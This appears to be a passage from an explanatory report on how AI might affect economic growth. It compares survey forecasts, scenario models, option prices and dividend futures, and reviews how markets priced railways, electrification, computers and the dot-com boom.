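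People asked specifically about AI expect a little more. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was GDP growth of 2.5% a year by 2030. If AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, the median economist expects growth of 3.3% by 2030 and the median AI expert 3.7%, according to Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect*.

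Karger and colleagues also found that experts disagree less about how fast AI will improve than about what very capable AI would do to the economy. For example, Moll and Imas (2026) call themselves extremely bullish on AI in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, but think that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4% to 5% is a more reasonable baseline.

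*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, compares three possible paths to 2030. It divides the economy into tasks, and the gain from AI depends on how many tasks AI can do, how widely people use it, and how much it saves on each. Tasks that AI can't do limit the total gain. For example, making contract review cheaper doesn't speed up the building of a house. GDP in 2030 is 1.6% higher than without AI in the modest scenario, 8.3% higher in the substantial one and 32% higher in the extreme one, where growth reaches 15% a year.

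In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income also falls from 60% to 45%. Capital would then receive 55% of an economy about a third larger, so capital owners' income would be roughly 80% higher than without AI. Existing shareholders wouldn't get all of this increase, because the new capital has to be paid for.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios, but the surveys allow a rough comparison. Economists told to assume rapid AI progress forecast 3.3% growth in 2030. If growth rises steadily to that rate from 2% in 2025, GDP in 2030 will be about 4% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%, so even these economists expect only about half the GDP gain in the substantial scenario.

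It is harder to tell what growth the general public expects. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do, how widely people would use it and how much it would save. When they put the median answers into their model, GDP came out about 8% higher by 2030. Yet when Karger and colleagues asked the public about growth directly, the median forecast was 2.5%, the same as everyone else's. Either people don't see what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or they expect obstacles that the model leaves out.

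### Options and the range of outcomes

Most surveys report a median, which gives little information about extreme outcomes. Option prices can provide more. A call option gives its owner the right to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike price, on a later date. Suppose the S&P 500 is at 7,300, and a one-year call costs $60 with a strike price of 9,000 and $55 with one of 9,100. An investor who buys the first and sells the second pays $5. She collects $100 if the index ends above 9,100 and nothing if it ends below 9,000. Ignoring interest, the options are priced as if the index had a 5% chance of rising by about a quarter or more.

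Repeating this for every strike price gives a whole distribution. If $C$ is the price of a call with strike price $K$ that expires in $T$ years, and $r$ is the interest rate, the probability density is

$$q(K)=e^{rT}\,\frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial K^2}$$

Like other market prices, these probabilities reflect how much a dollar is worth in each outcome. In Chen's example, option prices would imply about a 3% yearly chance of a singularity instead of 1%. If the household's consumption rose by 50% along with everyone else's, option prices would imply only 0.2%.

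Most share options traded expire within a year. Buyers usually want protection against a fall in the near future, and a bank that sells a ten-year option has to manage the risk for ten years. Options on long-term interest rates can run for much longer, but they are usually based on nominal rates, so an option that pays out if rates reach 10% could do so because of high inflation as well as fast growth.

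For these reasons, options have so far contributed little to the evidence on AI and growth. They play a small part in the work of Andrews and Farboodi, who control for expected stock-market volatility, which economists usually calculate from options expiring in about a month.

### Dividend futures

Dividend futures extend further ahead. The buyer agrees today on a price for the dividends that the companies in an index will pay in a particular year, up to about ten years away. Unlike a share price, the prices of contracts for different years show when investors expect dividends to grow.

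S&P 500 dividend futures prices are surprisingly low. They imply that dividends will fall after adjusting for inflation, according to *Why Are Investors Ebullient About Equities but Dour Over Dividends* (2026) by CME Group, the exchange that runs this market. CME Group's *The Growing Divide Between Equity Indices and Dividend Futures* reports that the index has risen by 275% since 2016, while the dividends priced in for the decade ahead have risen by only 76%. The index therefore costs about twice as much per dollar of those dividends as it did in 2016.

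The share market and the futures market can both be right, although CME Group argues that they can't. Technology companies pay small dividends, and those building data centres have little cash to spare, so their shareholders may expect to receive most of their money after 2036. Futures prices also include a discount for risk. If investors expect real dividends to grow by 2.5% a year and want 3% a year for bearing the risk, futures prices will be about 0.5% lower for each year further ahead. In most years since 2015, companies have paid more in dividends than futures prices implied. CME Group attributes part of the gap to banks that sell dividend futures to hedge other products.

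Still, the futures are hard to reconcile with one step in Wachter and Wachter's calculation. To get the 4% yearly chance of a boom after 2030, they subtract the S&P 500's dividend yield of about 1% from a required real return of 8%, and conclude that investors expect real dividends to grow by 7% a year in the long run. That is much faster than any growth rate implied by the futures. It also overstates growth in total dividends, because companies buy back shares and so divide their dividends among fewer of them. If buybacks reduce the number of shares by 1.5% a year, total dividends need to grow by only about 5.5% a year for dividends per share to grow by 7%.

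### Growth to 2030, method by method

The methods measure different things, so the table keeps each result in its original form.

| Method | Result for the period to 2030 | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Investment (Wachter and Wachter) | GDP 5% higher, or 20% or 58% with further booms | Assumes the spending pays off; the chance of further booms is an assumption |
| News shocks | No estimate for AI yet | Too few years of data |
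| Professional forecasters (Philadelphia Fed) | GDP growth of 2.1% to 2.4% a year to 2029 | Doesn't separate out AI |
| Survey about AI (Karger and colleagues) | GDP growth of 2.5% a year; 3.3% to 3.7% by 2030 if AI progress is rapid | Medians hide extreme views |
| Scenarios (Korinek and colleagues) | GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher | No probabilities |
| Options | A range for share prices, mostly within a year | Short maturities; prices mix beliefs with attitudes to risk |
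| Dividend futures (CME Group) | Falling real dividends | Risk discount; omits buybacks and profits that companies reinvest |

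## How did markets price railways, electricity and computers?

ChatGPT's release is too recent to show how well investors judge AI, but they have a long record with earlier technologies. Railways, electricity and computers each spread through most of the economy, and each time investors bid up shares and then lost much of their money. Interest rates followed no common pattern. The United States had no inflation-protected bonds, which show real yields directly, until the late 1990s.

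### British railways in the 1840s

Interest rates were low when the railway boom began, and government bond yields gave no sign that railways were about to transform the country. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) reports that in 1844 Consols, British government bonds that paid 3% a year forever, reached their face value for the first time in over a century. At that price they yielded 3%. This was roughly a real yield, because Britain was on the gold standard and investors had little reason to expect lasting inflation.

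Railway investors hoped for much more than 3%. Several established lines paid dividends of 10%, and many shareholders came to expect the same. Odlyzko (2010) calculates in *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* that promoters of the lines Parliament approved in 1845 forecast profits of about 7%. Parliament approved 2,700 miles of new railway that year and 4,538 the next, when Britain had only about 2,500 miles in service. Construction spending peaked in 1847 at £44 million, compared with a national government budget of about £50 million.

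Campbell's index of established railway shares rose 72% between January 1843 and August 1845. By the end of 1850 it had fallen 57% from that peak. Including dividends, an investor who held these shares for all eight years earned about 7% in total, while one who held shares in other large companies earned 57%.

On the promoters' forecasts, the 4,000 miles of new line that opened between 1845 and 1850 should have earned £9.1 million a year, but Odlyzko estimates that they earned £6 million at most. Investors had trusted such forecasts partly because they misunderstood the railways of the 1830s. Those lines had carried over twice as many passengers as expected, but many passengers made only short trips, so revenue only matched the forecasts. According to Odlyzko's *This time is different*, the boom of the 1830s had also been profitable for investors, despite wild speculation.

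Campbell thinks investors were short-sighted but otherwise rational. Judged by current dividends alone, railway shares looked overpriced in 80 of the 417 weeks he studied. When he allowed for how dividends would change over the next two years, the overpricing disappeared. When he allowed for six years of changes, it reappeared in 41 weeks. Investors had apparently foreseen dividend changes over the next two years but little beyond. Odlyzko is harsher, arguing that public information was enough to show that even a 5% return was unachievable. Both could be right, because Campbell's test shows that investors priced railways consistently with other shares given their expectations, but not that they had good reasons for those expectations.

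The biggest gains went to people who subscribed for shares in new companies before trading began. In *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, Campbell and Turner (2012) find that businesspeople and local investors chose better projects than inexperienced investors, while railway insiders did no better than other experienced investors. Women and clergymen, whom satirists often portrayed as typical victims, provided only 1.2% of the capital. Landowners also gained, because land near a railway rose in value whether or not the line made money.

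Railways raised national productivity more slowly and by less than the excitement suggested. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 2004 that steam power, including railways, added about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in British labour productivity from 1830 to 1850, and about 0.4 points over the next twenty years. On Chow and colleagues' average estimate, an extra 0.4 points of growth would raise real yields by only about 0.2 points. Low yields on Consols were therefore not much of a mistake, even though railways transformed transport.

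### Electric factories and the share boom of the 1920s

Electric power became available around 1880, but American productivity didn't benefit much until the 1920s. In a 1990 article, the economic historian Paul David attributed the delay largely to the design of factories. A steam engine drove all the machines in a building through shafts and belts. At first, factory owners simply replaced the engine with a large electric motor, which saved little. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines to suit the work, often in new single-storey buildings. Owners had little reason to do this while their old factories still worked. Electric motors provided less than 5% of factory power around 1900, and their share passed half about twenty years later.

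Shares boomed in the decade when the gains arrived. The Dow Jones Industrial Average rose about sixfold between August 1921 and September 1929, then fell by 89% in under three years. The economist Irving Fisher had argued that inventions and industrial research justified high share prices. He lost his fortune, but later evidence partly supports him. Tom Nicholas found in 2008 that investors in the 1920s paid more for companies whose patents proved influential, and that the crash didn't especially lower the value of patents relative to buildings and machines. As in Campbell's study of railways, investors seem to have valued companies sensibly relative to each other, even if they overpaid for all of them.

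Bond yields did not rise with productivity. The yield on long-term US government bonds fell from over 5% in 1920 to about 3.3% in 1928. Much of the early fall reflected the end of wartime inflation, but yields kept falling after 1922, when consumer prices were fairly stable. The government was also repaying its war debt, which left investors with fewer bonds to buy. Without that repayment, faster growth might have visibly raised yields.

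Technical progress also continued after the 1929 crash. The economic historian Alexander Field estimates that total factor productivity grew even faster between 1929 and 1941 than in the 1920s. Households and manufacturers continued to get cheap power, but many shareholders never benefited, including those who had bought into Samuel Insull's electricity holding companies, which collapsed in 1932.

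### Computers and the fall in share prices in the 1970s

News of a better technology can also lower share prices from the start. US shares were worth more than a year's GDP in 1972 but only 45% of it by 1974, according to an early version of *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*. The ratio stayed there for a decade before climbing above 200% by 2000. In the published version, Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) argue that investors in the early 1970s already foresaw the effects of computers, and also foresaw that established companies would be slow to adopt them and that new companies would take much of the business.

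A stock-market index includes only companies that have already sold shares to the public. Suppose investors value all future profits at $100 billion and expect listed companies to earn all of them. If a new technology raises the total to $120 billion but 60% of it will go to companies that don't exist yet, the listed companies are now worth only $48 billion. Investors' optimism about the technology therefore lowers the index by about half, even though they now value total future profits more highly. Total market value recovers when the new companies list their shares in the 1980s and 1990s.

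This is possible but hard to confirm, because the economy was doing badly at the time, which gave investors a simpler reason to sell shares. Oil prices quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74, inflation reached double digits, and labour productivity growth slowed. In their 2000 working paper, Hobijn and Jovanovic say computers explain some facts that oil prices, market volatility and bubbles do not. But their account requires investors to have anticipated, by early 1973, a technology that showed little effect on national productivity for another two decades.

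The ratio of market value to GDP is also a poor measure of optimism over long periods. In *Technology and the Stock Market*, Jovanovic (2000) shows that the value of US shares rose about twelvefold relative to national output over 113 years, while business debt began and ended the period at about 40% of output. Part of the rise since the 1970s may therefore continue a trend that began before computers existed.

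### Real yields of 4% in the dot-com boom

By the late 1990s, faster productivity growth was visible in the official figures. Labour productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from the early 1970s until 1995 and by about 2.5% a year from then until 2000, according to a speech by Ben Bernanke quoted in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009). Forecasters noticed the change, and the median forecast in the Philadelphia Fed's survey for productivity growth over the next ten years rose by roughly a percentage point between the mid-1990s and 2001, to about 2.5%.

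The Treasury sold its first TIPS in January 1997. It sets each new issue's fixed interest rate just below the real yield at auction, so these rates show how the ten-year real yield changed.

| Ten-year TIPS first sold in | Fixed interest rate |
|---|---|
| January 1997 | 3.375% |
| January 1998 | 3.625% |
| January 1999 | 3.875% |
| January 2000 | 4.25% |
| January 2001 | 3.5% |
| January 2002 | 3.375% |
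| July 2003 | 1.875% |
| January 2005 | 1.625% |

The real yield's rise of almost 0.9 points up to January 2000 looks like what standard theory predicts. A one-point increase in expected growth would account for about half a point of it on Chow and colleagues' average estimate, and for all of it under the Ramsey rule with $\sigma$ at 1. The theory fits the years after 2000 much less well, because the real yield fell by over 2.5 points in five years while forecasters still expected productivity growth above 2%. Something other than expected growth must have made yields so high in 2000, so low in 2005, or both.

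One candidate is the extra yield that buyers wanted while TIPS were new and hard to trade. In January 1999, the ordinary ten-year Treasury yield was about 4.7% and the TIPS yield about 3.9%, so breakeven inflation was only 0.8%, although forecasters expected inflation of about 2.5%. Part of that gap arose because the autumn 1998 financial crisis had made investors unusually keen on ordinary Treasuries, which pushed those yields down. But TIPS yields probably also contained more than a percentage point of compensation for the difficulty of trading them. In the model by D'Amico, Kim and Wei, this compensation is likewise around a point or more in the early years.

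A calculation using ordinary Treasury yields instead of TIPS suggests a smaller effect at the peak. In January 2000 the ordinary ten-year yield averaged about 6.7%. Subtracting expected inflation of 2.5% gives a real yield of 4.2%, almost the same as the TIPS yield. The same calculation for January 2005 gives about 1.7%. This shows that the high real yield of 2000 was not just a result of the TIPS market being new. It doesn't prove that TIPS were easy to trade, because ordinary yields also include some compensation for inflation risk, which may have shrunk over those years.

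### Greenspan's policy

During the boom, unemployment fell in 1996 and 1997 below the level that many economists thought would push inflation up. Alan Greenspan, the chair of the Federal Reserve, suspected that companies were becoming more productive than the official data showed, and the Fed raised its policy rate only once in those two years, by a quarter of a point in March 1997. Inflation stayed low. The Fed cut rates three times in late 1998, after Russia defaulted and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly failed.

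Starting in June 1999, the Fed raised its rate from 4.75% to 6.5% in less than a year. Greenspan now argued that rising share prices were leading people to spend productivity gains before the economy could produce them. With inflation excluding food and energy at about 2.5%, the real policy rate was close to 4%. Klein reads the decade as evidence that real rates might have to rise more than compensation for inflation falls.

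The policy rate alone can't explain a ten-year real yield above 4%. If investors had expected a real rate of 4% for two years and 3% for the next eight, the average would have been 3.2%. Either they expected high real rates to last, which fits a belief in lasting productivity gains, or they wanted substantial extra compensation for holding long bonds. As a rough estimate, expected growth probably added between 0.5 and 1 percentage point to the yield, with the rest coming from a normal real rate, tight policy and the difficulty of trading TIPS.

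The Fed began cutting its policy rate after 2000 and had lowered it to 1% by June 2003. Ben Bernanke argued in 2005 that high saving in Asia and among oil exporters was holding down yields worldwide. The rate cuts and the high saving would both have lowered real yields even if investors had remained optimistic about American productivity.

### The share crash and the growth that followed

The Nasdaq index quadrupled between 1996 and March 2000, then fell back to its 1996 level by October 2002. In *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999) had interpreted the boom as a forecast of faster growth in output and productivity, so long as capital's share of income did not change. By the same reasoning, the crash should have meant that investors had lowered their expectations for productivity.

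Instead, output per hour grew by 3.5% a year from the end of 2000 to the end of 2003, faster than during the boom, despite a recession. The three-year average growth rate of total factor productivity rose from about 1% in 2002 to 2.5% in 2004 and 2005. Growth slowed later, when few people were still talking about a new economy. The crash was therefore a poor guide to productivity growth over the next several years, though forecasters who expected the faster growth to last a decade were also wrong.

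Customers gained more reliably than shareholders. Telecommunications companies spent billions of dollars on optical fibre, some of which was still unused when Pástor and Veronesi wrote in 2009. Amazon's shares lost over 90% of their value before the company became one of the world's largest, and Google did not list its shares until 2004. An investor who correctly predicted the internet's growth in 1999 could easily have bought shares in companies that did badly, or in a successful one at a price that its shares took a decade to regain.

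### How rational investors could produce a boom and crash

Pástor and Veronesi argue that share prices can rise and collapse in this way even if investors make no systematic mistakes. Their explanation depends on who bears the risk that a new technology will disappoint.

Suppose a share will pay $200 if the technology works well and $50 if it works badly, with equal chances. While only a few small companies use it, failure hardly affects anybody's total income. Investors can hold the share alongside many others, and they will pay the average of $125 (ignoring interest). Now suppose the whole economy is about to depend on the technology. If it works well, everybody's consumption rises by half, and if it works badly, everybody's falls by a quarter. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, an extra dollar is worth 0.44 times as much as now in the good case and 1.78 times as much in the bad one. Compared with a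 bond that pays the same in both cases, the share is worth

$$\frac{200\times 0.44+50\times 1.78}{0.44+1.78}\approx \$80$$

The share's price has fallen by over a third, although nobody has lowered their forecast of what it will pay. Investors can no longer diversify away the risk, because the other shares in their portfolios now depend on the technology too.

In the full model, investors start out not knowing how much the technology would raise the economy's return on capital. They watch the few companies that use it and revise their estimate, $\hat\psi$. Everybody else adopts it only if

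$$\hat\psi \ge \frac{-\ln(1-\kappa)}{A}+\frac{(\gamma-1)\,A\,s^2}{2}$$

Here $\kappa$ is the cost of converting to the technology as a fraction of capital, $\gamma$ is how much people dislike risk, $s$ is the remaining uncertainty about the gain, and $A$ grows with the number of years left to use it. With the paper's baseline values, the threshold is about 3.9 percentage points a year. Of that, 0.6 points covers the cost of conversion, and the rest compensates people for uncertainty.

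Good news therefore pushes share prices up by raising expected profits, but it also pushes them down by making adoption more likely, which raises the discount rate. At first, adoption is unlikely and the effect of higher expected profits is larger, so shares in the new companies soar. As $\hat\psi$ approaches the threshold, the effect of the rising discount rate becomes larger and these shares fall. Shares in older companies fall too, but by less.

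Investors don't see the crash coming because most technologies never reach large-scale adoption. Only about 2% do in the paper's simulations. Someone who studies the successful technologies afterwards repeatedly finds a boom and crash, but investors at the time could not have known that the technology would succeed. The model assumes a safe interest rate of zero, so it makes no prediction about Treasury yields. The discount rate rises only because shareholders want more compensation for risk.

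Pástor and Veronesi test the idea on the internet and on early American railways. If the Nasdaq's risk was spreading to the whole economy, the index should have moved increasingly with the rest of the market. Its beta, the percentage by which it tends to move when other shares move by 1%, doubled from 1.0 in 1997 to 2.0 in mid-2002. The beta of American railway shares rose from about 0.2 in 1850 to 1.8 in 1856, as lines were about to cross the Mississippi. Railway shares then lost 58% of their value between June 1853 and October 1857, compared with 34% for other shares.

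The internet evidence is stronger than the railway evidence, because each railway beta comes from only 36 monthly returns and a banking panic struck in 1857. Both tests are also somewhat circular, because Pástor and Veronesi infer the date of large-scale adoption partly from when beta peaked and prices bottomed out, and then find that these events fit the model.

### The case for mispricing

Two other booms fit the model badly. In *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, Campbell and Turner (2010) found little evidence of the same mechanism in British railway shares of the 1840s. Quinn (2016), in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance*, studied the British bicycle boom of the 1890s. Bicycle shares rose by more than 200% in early 1896 and lost 76% of their peak value by the end of 1898, and 122 of 141 companies went bankrupt, reorganised or closed. Yet the shares' beta hardly changed.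 Pástor and Veronesi could reply that their model was never meant for bicycles, which were not going to change everybody's income. But that would mean a very similar boom and crash happened without their mechanism, so speculation could have caused the others too.

The clearest case of mispricing came in March 2000, when the technology company 3Com sold a small part of its subsidiary Palm to the public. 3Com planned to give the rest to its own shareholders, about 1.5 Palm shares for each 3Com share. Palm closed its first day at $95, so a 3Com share should have been worth at least $143, but it closed at $82. Investors were in effect valuing the rest of 3Com, a profitable business with plenty of cash, at less than minus $60 a share. Changing risk cannot explain this gap, because each 3Com share included a claim on those Palm shares. Traders could not easily correct the prices because few Palm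 shares were available to borrow and sell short. The economists Owen Lamont and Richard Thaler found several such cases.

Such cases prove that some prices were wrong, but not that the whole market was mispriced. Wang and Chen cite evidence that sharp rises in an industry's shares make a crash more likely but don't necessarily lead to lower returns on average, which suggests that betting against every boom would not have been profitable. Pástor and Veronesi accept that irrationality may have contributed, and that their model can't explain the overinvestment in fibre, because investors in the model put almost nothing into the new technology before adopting it. The most plausible reading of the 1990s combines the two explanations. Rising risk could have lowered technology share prices generally, while many companies had been grossly overpriced to begin with.

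### Why the comparison with AI is limited

Historians remember railways, electricity and computers because they succeeded. To test investors' judgement fairly, researchers would also need to include technologies that attracted investment but achieved little, and check whether prices distinguished the two groups in advance. Nobody has assembled such a record. Even the sample of successes is tiny, and the two best-documented crashes, in the 1840s and in 2000, each had their own causes.

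The monetary systems also differed. Under the gold standard, a bad harvest could raise British interest rates because merchants paid for imported grain in gold. The Bank of England raised its rate from 2.5% to 3.5% in late 1845 for this reason, just as railway shares were falling. In the 1970s, high inflation was the main influence on American bond yields. In the 1990s, the Fed could let a productivity boom continue because inflation was low when it began, whereas in 2026 the Fed was raising rates to fight inflation.

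Earlier technologies raised productivity growth by much less than the larger claims about AI imply. The internet raised US labour productivity growth by one or two percentage points for about a decade, and railways and steam raised Britain's by less than half a point. These cases can help in judging an ordinary technology boom, but they offer almost no guide to how yields or share prices would react to growth of 10% or 30% a year.
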